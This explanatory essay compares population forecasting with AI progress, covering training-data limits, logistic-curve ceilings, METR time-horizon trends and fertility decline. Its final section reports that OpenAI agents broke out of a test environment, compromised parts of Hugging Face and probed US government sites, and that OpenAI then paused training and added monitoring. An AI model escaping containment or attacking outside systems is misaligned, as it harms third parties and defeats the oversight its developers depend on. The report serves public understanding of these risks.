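Villalobos and colleagues expect the supply of text on the web to grow slowly, by at most 10 percent a year, which would put the 2026 stock at no more than about 360 trillion tokens. Website owners can also withdraw text. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits training data, found in 2024 that over a quarter of the most important actively maintained sources in one widely used dataset had barred AI crawlers.

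So far there is little sign of a shortage of training text. OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently fallen faster, and a severe shortage should have slowed that fall. Better methods could explain the faster fall, though, even if datasets had stopped growing.

### Using the same text again

Repetition is the simplest substitute. Muennighoff and colleagues measured its value in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) by training models on the same text for different numbers of passes. They found almost no loss for up to four passes, after which each further pass taught the model less. In their fitted formula, n passes through a text are worth

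1 + 15.4 × (1 − exp(−(n − 1)/15.4))

times as much as one pass.

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes several passes over the data, so more repetition would add little, but training methods can improve. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues kept the dataset at 200 million tokens and let compute grow. Models trained in the ordinary way soon began to memorise the text. By penalising memorisation much more strongly and averaging the predictions of several models, the researchers estimated that they could match the results of ordinary training on about five times as much data. Their dataset was more than a million times smaller than the stock of web text, so the gain may not carry over to the largest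 models.

Developers can also make a model bigger without giving it more text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could be equivalent to increasing compute by up to a hundredfold before gains level off. If compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase would take just under three years.

### Text written by models

Models can write enough to completely change the supply of text. By early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year.

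Training on model-generated text can make later models worse. Suppose a fact appears once in every thousand sentences of human writing, and a model generates a thousand sentences to train its successor. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the successor can't learn it or reproduce it for the next model. Over many generations, rare facts and unusual phrases disappear. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse.

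Their main experiments replaced most or all of the human text in each generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. In a simple mathematical case, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old, but never exceeds 1.64 times its starting value if the data accumulate. Developers keep their old datasets, so accumulation is closer to real practice, although the web is filling with text from models.

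Rewriting human text seems to work better than having a model invent it. In 2025, Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, compared two ways of reusing the same encyclopedia text. A model trained ten times on the original answered 23.8 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten different rewritings answered 28.9 percent correctly.

Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. On large datasets, models trained on a mix of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, and model-invented textbook-style material alone was worse. By these results, synthetic text is a good supplement to human writing but not yet a replacement. Rewriting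 can help a model learn a fact, but it can only supply facts already in the original text or the rewriting model.

### Images, video and private messages

Training on images and video would delay a data shortage by less than their volume suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, counting each image or second of video as 30 tokens. Adding these to the 510 trillion tokens of raw web text would roughly quadruple the supply, enough for 1.6 years of growth at 2.4-fold a year. This assumes that a token of video is as useful for training as a token of text. Earlier experiments found that training on several media together can help, but nobody has shown that video can replace text on this scale.

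Private messages and closed social networks might hold another two quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using this data would postpone the limit by about a year and a half, but they think large-scale use is unlikely because it would violate users' privacy and because competing companies hold different parts of the data. Scientific instruments produce far more data than people write, though it is unclear how much a language model could learn from, say, gene sequences.

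### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning removes the need for human text more completely. A model tries to solve a mathematics problem or write a program, a computer checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. AlphaZero had already mastered chess and Go this way, by playing against itself without training on any human games.

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that the method works for language models. The company trained R1-Zero with automatic checks and no human-written solutions to copy. This training raised the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 16 percent to over 70 percent. But R1-Zero started from a model already trained on trillions of tokens of human text, so reinforcement learning supplemented that text rather than replacing it.

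Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to a model's abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. This suggests that training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reported that a model trained for longer found solutions the original model never produced, so the limit observed in the first paper may come from short training runs rather than the method.

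Checked tasks provide little information for the compute they use. A pass or fail mark carries at most one bit, even if the attempt took 10,000 tokens, whereas human text gives the model something to predict at every token. The model must also succeed occasionally, because it learns nothing from the marks if every attempt fails. Developers therefore need compute and a steady supply of suitable tasks, instead of more web pages.

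### Work that is hard to check

None of these substitutes is a reliable way to judge work such as a research plan, a legal strategy or a novel. Developers can ask people to compare answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers they prefer. The main model then learns to produce whatever the reward model rates highly, including bad answers that it overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they trained a language model against a small one, its true quality rose at first and then fell. They described the change in quality as

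d(α − β ln d)

where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks when ln d = α/β − 1. If training continues to about 2.7 times that distance, the formula gives no remaining improvement at all. Larger reward models and more human comparisons postpone the peak, but then good feedback is again the scarce resource.

Written checklists can help. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model grade medical and scientific answers against specific criteria, which worked better than asking it for one overall score. A checklist works only if an expert knows in advance what a good answer should contain, and in original research experts often don't.

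Money can buy some of the missing feedback. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Paying people to write bulk text therefore makes little sense, but a few thousand expert judgements can be far more useful than the same number of web pages. More spending won't bring quick feedback on a research direction, because that depends on how the research turns out.

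## Ceilings fitted too early: logistic curves for populations and for AI

Malthus and Ehrlich inferred a limit to population from the food supply. Other forecasters used population counts alone, fitting a logistic curve to them and taking its ceiling as the limit. The best-known of these forecasters put the ceiling too low. When three researchers applied the method to AI in 2026, new models passed their ceiling within weeks.

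### Verhulst's simplest assumption

Verhulst published the logistic equation in 1838. The British statistician Udny Yule told the story in a 1925 lecture, which Shulman (1997), in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, quotes at length. Verhulst had given up the work for lack of data, and published it only because the statistician Adolphe Quetelet invited him to. He started from exponential growth and subtracted a term for crowding:

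dp/dt = mp − np²

Here p is the population, m the starting growth rate and m/n the ceiling. Verhulst had no evidence for the squared term. He wrote in 1845 that one could invent endless hypotheses about how growth slows, and that he had chosen the simplest.

Verhulst's estimate of the population ceiling depended heavily on the equation he chose for the slowdown in growth. In 1845 he put Belgium's ceiling at 6.6 million people. Two years later he used a different equation and got 9.4 million. Belgium now has nearly 12 million people.

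The MAA, an American association of mathematicians, credits Verhulst with a far better forecast for the United States. In 1840, it reports, he used the first five censuses to predict the population of 1940 and was off by less than 1 percent. If so, he was lucky. On a logistic curve, the reciprocal of the population approaches 1/K exponentially, so the remaining gap shrinks by the same factor in equal periods. Three evenly spaced counts are therefore enough to calculate the ceiling. If z₀, z₁ and z₂ are their reciprocals, then

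1/K = (z₀z₂ − z₁²) / (z₀ + z₂ − 2z₁)

The table applies this formula to the American censuses from 1790 to 1840.

| Censuses used | Ceiling (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1790, 1800, 1810 | none |
| 1800, 1810, 1820 | 34 |
| 1810, 1820, 1830 | none |
| 1820, 1830, 1840 | 184 |
| 1790, 1810, 1830 | 79 |
| 1800, 1820, 1840 | 145 |

"None" means that growth sped up slightly between the counts, so no ceiling fits them. The first, third and fifth censuses give a ceiling of 79 million, which the country passed soon after 1900. Moving all three dates by ten years nearly doubles the ceiling. The counts were fairly good, but the calculation depends on how much growth slowed, and American growth had barely begun to slow, falling from 35 percent in the 1790s to 33 percent in the 1830s. Verhulst seems to have understood this, since his 1845 memoir uses the United States as an example of growth that land shortages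 had not yet affected.

### Pearl and Reed's 197 million

Other scholars forgot Verhulst's papers, and Pearl and Reed arrived at the same curve independently in 1920. They assumed that a population grows in proportion to its present size and to the capacity of the land that it has not yet used. By then they had thirteen censuses, from 1790 to 1910. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, give the fitted curve, in millions of people, as

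N = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 exp(−0.0313t))

where t is the number of years since 1780. The curve passes exactly through the counts of 1790, 1850 and 1910. Its inflection point comes when the second term of the denominator equals 1, which is after about 134 years, in 1914. The data therefore reached 47 percent of the supposed ceiling, whereas Verhulst's had covered only the earliest part of the curve.

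The next table compares census counts with the 1920 curve and a second curve that Pearl and colleagues fitted in 1940. The later counts come from *U.S. Population Data*, a mathematics handout from Texas A&M University.

| Year | 1920 curve (millions) | 1940 curve (millions) | Census (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | – | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | – | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | – | 131.4 |
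| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |
| Ceiling | 197.3 | 184.0 | – |

The first curve was still accurate four decades after the last count used to fit it, falling less than 2 percent below the actual population. But the population passed the curve's ceiling in about 1967 and was 52 percent above the curve by 2000.

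The 1940 revision is more instructive because it moved the ceiling in the wrong direction. The 1940 census came in almost 4 percent below the forecast, so Pearl and colleagues fitted a new curve to all sixteen census counts. With three more decades of data than in 1920, they lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The population passed that figure in about 1962. The Depression had reduced both births and immigration, but a logistic curve has no term for a temporary slowdown, so the fit could only represent it as an approach to the ceiling.

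Pearl and his colleagues found that both curves fitted the record "very well" and put off choosing between them until the 1950 census.

They had always attached a condition to their forecasts. A population would stay on its curve only if no "serious or cataclysmic" change occurred in the conditions of its growth, including economic and social ones. If one did, they would fit a new curve. The condition is reasonable, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, since one can blame any miss on changed conditions. Conditions had also changed enormously before 1910. The equation describes growth in an area of fixed limits, but the United States had expanded across a continent while the censuses were being taken.

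Pearl and Reed had enough data to describe the curve the country's population was following, but the population later departed from that curve. A shortage of data therefore explains the scattered ceilings from before 1840 but not this failure.

A logistic curve fitted to every U.S. census up to 2000 has a ceiling of 443 million, according to *U.S. Population Data*. But it puts the 1790 population at 7.8 million, about twice the real number. No single logistic curve fits both ends of the American record, so there is little reason to trust the new ceiling more than the old ones.

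Pearl and Reed's estimate for the whole world failed sooner. In 1924 they put the ceiling at about 2.03 billion, and world population passed it within about five years. In 1936 Pearl and Sophia Gould raised the estimate to 2.65 billion, which the population passed in the early 1950s.

### The projections that the baby boom broke

Many demographers of the 1930s and 1940s distrusted Pearl's curve and projected population from births and deaths instead, but they too expected growth to end soon. American women were having about 2.2 children each in the mid-1930s, close to the replacement level of the time, and fertility had been falling for more than a century.

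The blog post *Population projections 50 years into the future are fantasy* quotes a 1930 article that said the United States would "certainly" have no more than 185 million people in 2000. In the 1940s, Time reported that Warren Thompson, a leading demographer at Miami University in Ohio, expected the country's population to reach some 160 million by 1975 and then decline, with most of north-western Europe declining sooner. The United States reached 160 million in about 1953 and had around 216 million people in 1975.

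Births had risen from about 2.4 million a year in the mid-1930s to more than 4 million a year in the late 1950s, when women were having about 3.7 children each. In *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*, the economist Davis called the resulting growth "wholly unexpected" and pointed to a rise in the share of people who were married and a fall in the age at marriage.

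Timing explains part of the error. Suppose every couple has two children, but over a decade the age at which couples have them rises by one year. That decade then has only nine years' worth of births, so the birth rate drops by 10 percent even though no family ends up smaller. Something like this happened in the Depression, when many couples put off marriage and children. After the war, they had the children they had put off, in the same years that younger couples were starting early. Families also became larger, which a change in timing can't explain.

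Demographers were slow to give up the idea that population was nearing a ceiling. At first they treated the extra births as a temporary bulge in a population that was about to stop growing. In the mid-1950s, after a decade of high birth rates, some suggested that a mature population might occasionally have such bulges. The US Census Bureau eventually raised its projections, but then births fell again, and the population in 1975 was below the lowest projection the Bureau had published four years earlier.

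### Why early data do not contain the ceiling

The table shows how far growth on a logistic curve has slowed, and how many doublings remain, at different shares of the ceiling.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.3 |
| 25% | 75% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.0 |

When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 10 percent lower than at the start, but just 3.3 doublings remain. The American population in the nineteenth century would have taken about 80 years to double that many times. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months would take a year, or somewhat longer because growth slows as it approaches the ceiling.

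To notice the slowdown in time, a forecaster must measure the growth rate to within a few percent and be sure it was constant to begin with. In the example below, someone has measured a quantity once a year for five years and fitted two logistic curves, one with a ceiling of 200 and the other with a ceiling of 2,000.

| Year | Measured | Curve with ceiling 200 | Curve with ceiling 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
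| 0 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 29.9 | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| 4 | 40.8 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| 5 | 57.5 | 56.0 | 58.4 |
| 10 | ? | 148 | 295 |
| 15 | ? | 191 | 998 |

Both curves stay within 3 percent of every measurement. The curve with the lower ceiling starts with a slightly higher growth rate, 40 percent a year instead of 35, which hides its earlier slowdown. By year 5 the quantity is more than a quarter of the way to the lower ceiling, and there is still no good reason to prefer either curve based on the data, but by year 15 their forecasts differ by a factor of five.

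Real measurements of AI are much noisier than this. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

Early data can't locate a ceiling, but they can sometimes show that a quantity is not on a simple logistic curve. Yule pointed out in 1925 that the growth rate on such a curve falls continuously from the start. A population whose growth rate keeps rising therefore can't be following one. Yule suggested that it might be moving from a slow cycle of growth to a faster one, as when a farming country industrialises, or that it might consist of two populations on separate curves.

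### METR's record since 2025

The growth rate of METR's time horizons has risen in this way. The table lists METR's successive estimates of the doubling time, converted to months.

| Published | Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 170 | 7 months |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | the same 170 | 5.4 months |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 228 | 4.3 months |
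| January 2026 | since 2024 | the same 170 | 3.6 months |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 228 | 2.9 months |
| November 2026 | recent public models | new, harder tasks | 3.6 months |

The first figure comes from Kwa and colleagues and the last from Kinniment and colleagues, who found time horizons of up to 27 hours.

Part of the variation in doubling times comes from changes to the tasks. In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and that of GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. This shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the models had not changed. The difference between 2.9 months in January and 3.6 in November is of similar size, so it is poor evidence that progress slowed. The fall from seven months to less than four is too large for the task changes to explain, and it also appears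 on the original 170 tasks.

A set of tasks can measure time horizons only up to a limit, unlike the censuses Pearl used, which can count any number of people. Even the enlarged set had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A plateau in the measured time horizon could therefore come from the tasks alone.

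The measure has another weakness. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that including uncertainty about the human times changes doubling times by less than 10 percent.

The first published trend turned out too low. The best public model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. At the published rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. It actually reached 27 hours, which implies a doubling every 4.2 months if results from the different sets of tasks are comparable.

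Bolder forecasts have instead been too high. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes a scenario of very fast progress, with time horizons of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. In early 2026 a METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that models would probably exceed 100 hours by the end of the year on the kind of software tasks METR uses. At the November pace, going from 27 hours to 100 takes almost seven months.

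### A ceiling of about 200 minutes

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, preprint, 9 February 2026) challenged the exponential reading of METR's data. It fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint. Kwa and colleagues had earlier fitted a logistic curve to data up to March 2025 and found an inflection point far in the future.

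The preprint gives the date of the inflection point but not the ceiling, which for a logistic curve is twice the value at that point. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The value at the inflection point in early June was therefore about 100 minutes, and the ceiling is about 200 minutes, or 3 hours and 20 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already reached 173 minutes, most of the way to that ceiling.

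Models exceeded this ceiling almost at once. In December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint, METR had published a figure of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks. Its confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that result alone did not refute the curve. Eleven days after the preprint, METR added a figure of more than 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, although it corrected a mistake in its method the following month. The November 2026 figure of 27 hours is about eight times the implied ceiling. The change of tasks moved GPT-5's figure by 55 percent, so it can hardly account for a gap that large.

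The fitting method helps to explain the low ceiling. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors measured in minutes, and their curve missed by about five minutes on a typical model. That error is small for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but about as long as GPT-4's time horizon. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes that also passes near the latest models gives GPT-4 a time horizon of a few seconds, but METR measured more than five minutes. The curve could fit the first five years of the record poorly with almost no increase in the total squared error. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of time horizons, so a twofold error counts equally for old and new models.

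Giving recent models more weight can be justified when the question is whether growth has begun to slow, but it makes the result depend on a few points, much as the American ceiling of 1940 depended on one bad decade. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different methods make the comparison with METR's curve unfair, and that they tested every curve only on the data used to fit it.

### Base models and reasoning

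Ge and colleagues also offered a more interesting model with two parts. One is the base ability that a language model gets from pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning. The other is the ability to reason step by step, which developers began to train for directly in 2024. The two multiply:

h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

Here h is the time horizon, B and R are logistic curves over time for base ability and reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. R applies only to models trained to reason. The fit puts the inflection point of B at 21 November 2024 and that of R at 6 June 2026. According to this fit, progress from scaling up base models was already slowing when reasoning became the main source of progress, and progress from reasoning would later slow too.

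This model passes Yule's test, which the simple curve fails, because a second technology can raise the growth rate for a while. Outside evidence also supports the split. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the 2024 speed-up in several measures besides its capability index, but adds that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

The evidence for when the reasoning boom will end is much weaker. At most seven of the 15 models were reasoning models, and all of them came out before the supposed inflection point. The ceiling for R is therefore estimated only from data on the left side of its curve, where curves with ceilings tenfold apart looked the same in the earlier example.

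The two-part model's forecast stayed close to METR's original seven-month trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Extending that trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a time horizon of roughly six hours in July. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that in February, so both forecasts were too low months before they were due to diverge. The trend that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November shows no sign of levelling off, although a plateau that began in the summer would barely be visible yet.

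Ge and colleagues said their goal was to "highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". They called continued exponential growth plausible and did not present either curve as a reliable prediction. Results since February have supported their point about fragility, though perhaps not in the way they expected, because both their logistic curve and the original exponential were far too low.

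### One S-curve after another

In the preprint, Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about technologies that multiply one another's effects. If k logistic curves of the same shape each rise from 0 to 1, with inflection points spaced evenly in time, their product grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection point.

Between the first inflection point and the last, the growth rate declines in steps. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Each logistic curve adds nearly 1 per unit of time to the total growth rate until it nears its inflection point, and almost nothing well after that point. With three curves, the total is about 3 at the start, then 2, then 1, then zero. Ge and colleagues describe the middle stretch as exponential growth with a shrinking base.

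The theorem assumes a fixed number of technologies, all present from the start. Steady exponential growth requires a new curve to start rising as each old one flattens. Suppose that every innovation multiplies time horizons by ten over a year and then adds nothing more. If one innovation arrives each year, time horizons grow tenfold annually without interruption. If innovations stop arriving, growth ends within about a year, and the earlier data would contain no sign of it. The exponential trend in this case is real, but it reflects the supply of innovations more than the effect of any one of them.

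American population grew in a comparable way. New territory, railways, factories and immigration each added room for more people, and their combined effect appeared in the census totals as one smooth curve. Pearl and Reed extended that curve as though nothing further would be added. The ceilings they fitted were also close to the population at the time. Their first ceiling for the world was only a few percent above the 1924 population, and their second was about 20 percent above the 1936 population. The implied AI ceiling of 200 minutes was 16 percent above the best model's result in the data.

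A logistic fit will tend to do this whenever growth has recently slowed, for whatever reason. A longer slowdown is better evidence. Bradshaw and colleagues, who put the maximum world population at about 12 billion, had sixty years of falling growth rates, whereas Ge and colleagues had a few months of apparent slowing in noisy data.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that fitting better curves will not show how many more innovations are coming. They leave it to people who know the technology to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely. Their model has no term for AI's own contribution to research, which is the most obvious candidate for a third curve. METR already credits that contribution with most of Anthropic's recent speed-up.

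## Growth slowed by choice: smaller families and limits on AI development

World population growth slowed mainly because people wanted fewer children and became better able to avoid having more. Crowding, which slows growth on a logistic curve, had little to do with it. The United Nations estimates that the world's total fertility rate fell from about 5 in the early 1960s to a little over 2.2 today.

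Shortages of food or space don't seem to explain the fall in births, since they would have lowered births most in hungry, crowded countries. Burundi is one of the world's poorest countries and has about 500 people per square kilometre, yet women there have nearly five children each, compared with about 1.3 in Finland, which has about 18 people per square kilometre.

Surveys also suggest that family size is a choice. In *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (1994), the economist Lant Pritchett compared developing countries and found that the number of children women wanted accounted for about 90 percent of the differences in the number they had. A mother of six may be reluctant to say she wanted three, which would inflate that figure, but Pritchett got similar results with measures less open to this bias.

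### Why people wanted fewer children

Around 1960, nearly one child in five died before age five, compared with about one in 27 now. A woman with five children could then expect about four to survive. At today's death rate, it takes only 4.2 births to have four surviving children. Replacing fewer lost children therefore explains less than a third of the fall from 5 births per woman to 2.2. Parents may also have stopped having extra children in case some died, but better survival can't always have come first, because birth rates in the United States began to fall around 1800, decades before child mortality did.

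Educated women have fewer children almost everywhere, though families that send girls to school differ from others in many ways. Nigeria's introduction of free primary education in 1976 allowed a better test of schooling's effect, because schooling expanded much more in some regions than in others. Osili and Long (2008) used those differences to estimate that each extra year of school led to about 0.26 fewer children per woman by age 25. Paid work means that women give up more income when they take time to raise children, but its effect on fertility depends on childcare and on what employers allow. Among rich countries, those with more women in work no longer have lower fertility.

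Children also became more expensive. They can help on a farm from an early age, but in a city with compulsory schooling they cost their parents money for years. The economist Gary Becker argued that parents respond by having fewer children and spending more on each. Bleakley and Lange (2009) tested this by studying a campaign against hookworm in the American South in the 1910s. Hookworm rarely kills children but makes it hard for them to learn, so the campaign made schooling more worthwhile without saving many lives. Fertility fell most where the infection had been most common.

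Fertility in much of Europe fell by roughly half between the 1870s and the 1930s, when couples relied mostly on withdrawal, abstinence and abortion. Modern contraception later made small families easier to achieve.

Ideas about the right family size spread too. The Princeton European Fertility Project, which traced the decline province by province, found that fertility often began to fall at about the same time in neighbouring areas that shared a language, even when their economies differed. In Brazil, the Globo television network showed soap operas whose heroines mostly had one child or none, and its signal reached different areas in different years. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) found that births fell slightly after the signal arrived, with the largest fall among poorer women.

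Each study that isolates one cause finds an effect much smaller than the worldwide fall of nearly three births per woman, so several causes must have worked together. They probably also strengthened one another. For example, a mother who has been to school is more likely to know about contraception and to want schooling for her own children.

### What family-planning programmes and China's limits added

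A programme in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, gives the best evidence on how much governments can speed a fall in fertility without compulsion. From 1977, health workers took contraceptives door to door in about half of 141 villages. Joshi and Schultz found that fertility in those villages was about 15 percent lower than in the others by 1982, and that the gap lasted until 1996. Fertility also fell in the other villages.

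Estimates for the whole developing world vary more. Bongaarts, Mauldin and Phillips (1990) calculated that without family-planning programmes, women there would have had 5.4 children each in the early 1980s instead of 4.2, a difference of 22 percent. Pritchett thought programmes mattered much less, because women in countries with strong programmes tended to want fewer children already. The Matlab result is closer to the higher estimate, but few governments ran programmes as intensive as Matlab's.

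China went much further, and its government says its birth limits prevented 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015) reject that figure, pointing out that fertility had already fallen from nearly 6 in 1970 to below 3 in 1979, before the one-child policy took full effect. Thailand's fertility fell steeply in the same period without compulsory limits. Goodkind (2017), however, used the experience of other countries to estimate that the limits had left China with 360 to 520 million fewer people by 2015.

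The two sides are partly counting different policies. Goodkind's estimate starts with the "later, longer, fewer" campaign of the 1970s, which pressed couples to marry late, space their children and have fewer of them. Local officials often enforced it harshly, so the fall in fertility before 1979 was not purely a matter of private choice. Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019) combined data from other countries into a "synthetic China" without either policy. By their estimate, the earlier campaign lowered fertility considerably, but the one-child policy, with its forced abortions and sterilisations, reduced it little further.

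If the growth rate of the late 1960s had continued, the world would have had about 3 billion more people in 2022 than it did. Even Goodkind's upper estimate of 520 million is less than a fifth of that gap.

### The "peoplo-stat" and self-defeating forecasts

Von Foerster and colleagues wanted to control population deliberately with a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold it at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. They calculated that keeping the population constant would mean cutting the 1960 birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. The methods they listed included legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

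Nobody built the device, but the birth rate has since halved, and women now have slightly more than two children on average. Parents do not adjust their families to the size of the world population, however, so nothing makes fertility settle at replacement level. About two thirds of people now live in countries where fertility is below that level. Until the late 1990s, United Nations projections assumed that fertility in most countries would eventually settle at replacement level (PRB, 2002).

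A forecast can prove wrong because people believe it and act to prevent it. The clearest case is China. Song Jian, a missile scientist, learned about European population models on a trip abroad in 1978 and calculated that China could have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has shown how much these projections influenced the one-child policy. In India, alarm about population contributed to a campaign that carried out more than 8 million sterilisations in 1976–77, many of them under pressure. Voters removed the government in 1977, and the backlash hindered voluntary family planning.

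Self-defeat explains much less of the slowdown in the world as a whole. Fertility peaked in the early 1960s, so Ehrlich's 1968 book came too late to start the decline, and the 1960 doomsday article can hardly have caused it within a few years. But concern about population was older than both, and India had begun a national family-planning programme in 1952. Brazil's government had no large programme of this kind before the 1980s, yet fertility there fell from about 6 children per woman in 1960 to below 4 by the mid-1980s. Alarm can have lowered fertility only through the programmes it inspired, so its effect cannot have been larger than theirs.

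### Customers, investors and public opinion

Customers, investors and laboratories are the private actors whose choices could slow AI's growth. Customers could buy less, but *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of its Astra model was straining its supply of compute.

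Caution about AI had not yet limited spending on it, although the amount of money available still may. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident decisions about safety.

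Public opinion is much less favourable to rapid growth. AP-NORC's October 2026 poll report, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent thought development was too slow. But these views are hard to act on individually. A couple who want two children can stop at two, but someone who wants slower AI development achieves almost nothing by cancelling a subscription. Public opinion can affect the pace mainly through elections, laws and pressure on companies.

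### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice stopped some of its training in 2026. In July its agents broke out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It also put its largest training run on hold and introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

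The other pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The company expected to pause again as new problems appeared.

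OpenAI also published data on how a restriction changed its use of compute. On 7 August, the company confined Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent over the following week, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2 percent. That rise offset about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this compute, and that the total fell by about 2 percent.

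OpenAI concluded that compute stays valuable under new controls and moves to other uses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that this happened inside a company that wanted its restriction to work. The restriction did not fail, because its purpose was to contain one model, not to slow research as a whole. But anyone who wants to slow the overall pace would have to limit total compute or control where the freed compute goes.

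Anthropic did not join the August pause. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, it said a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were delaying some releases or giving selected partners access first.

### Agreements and laws

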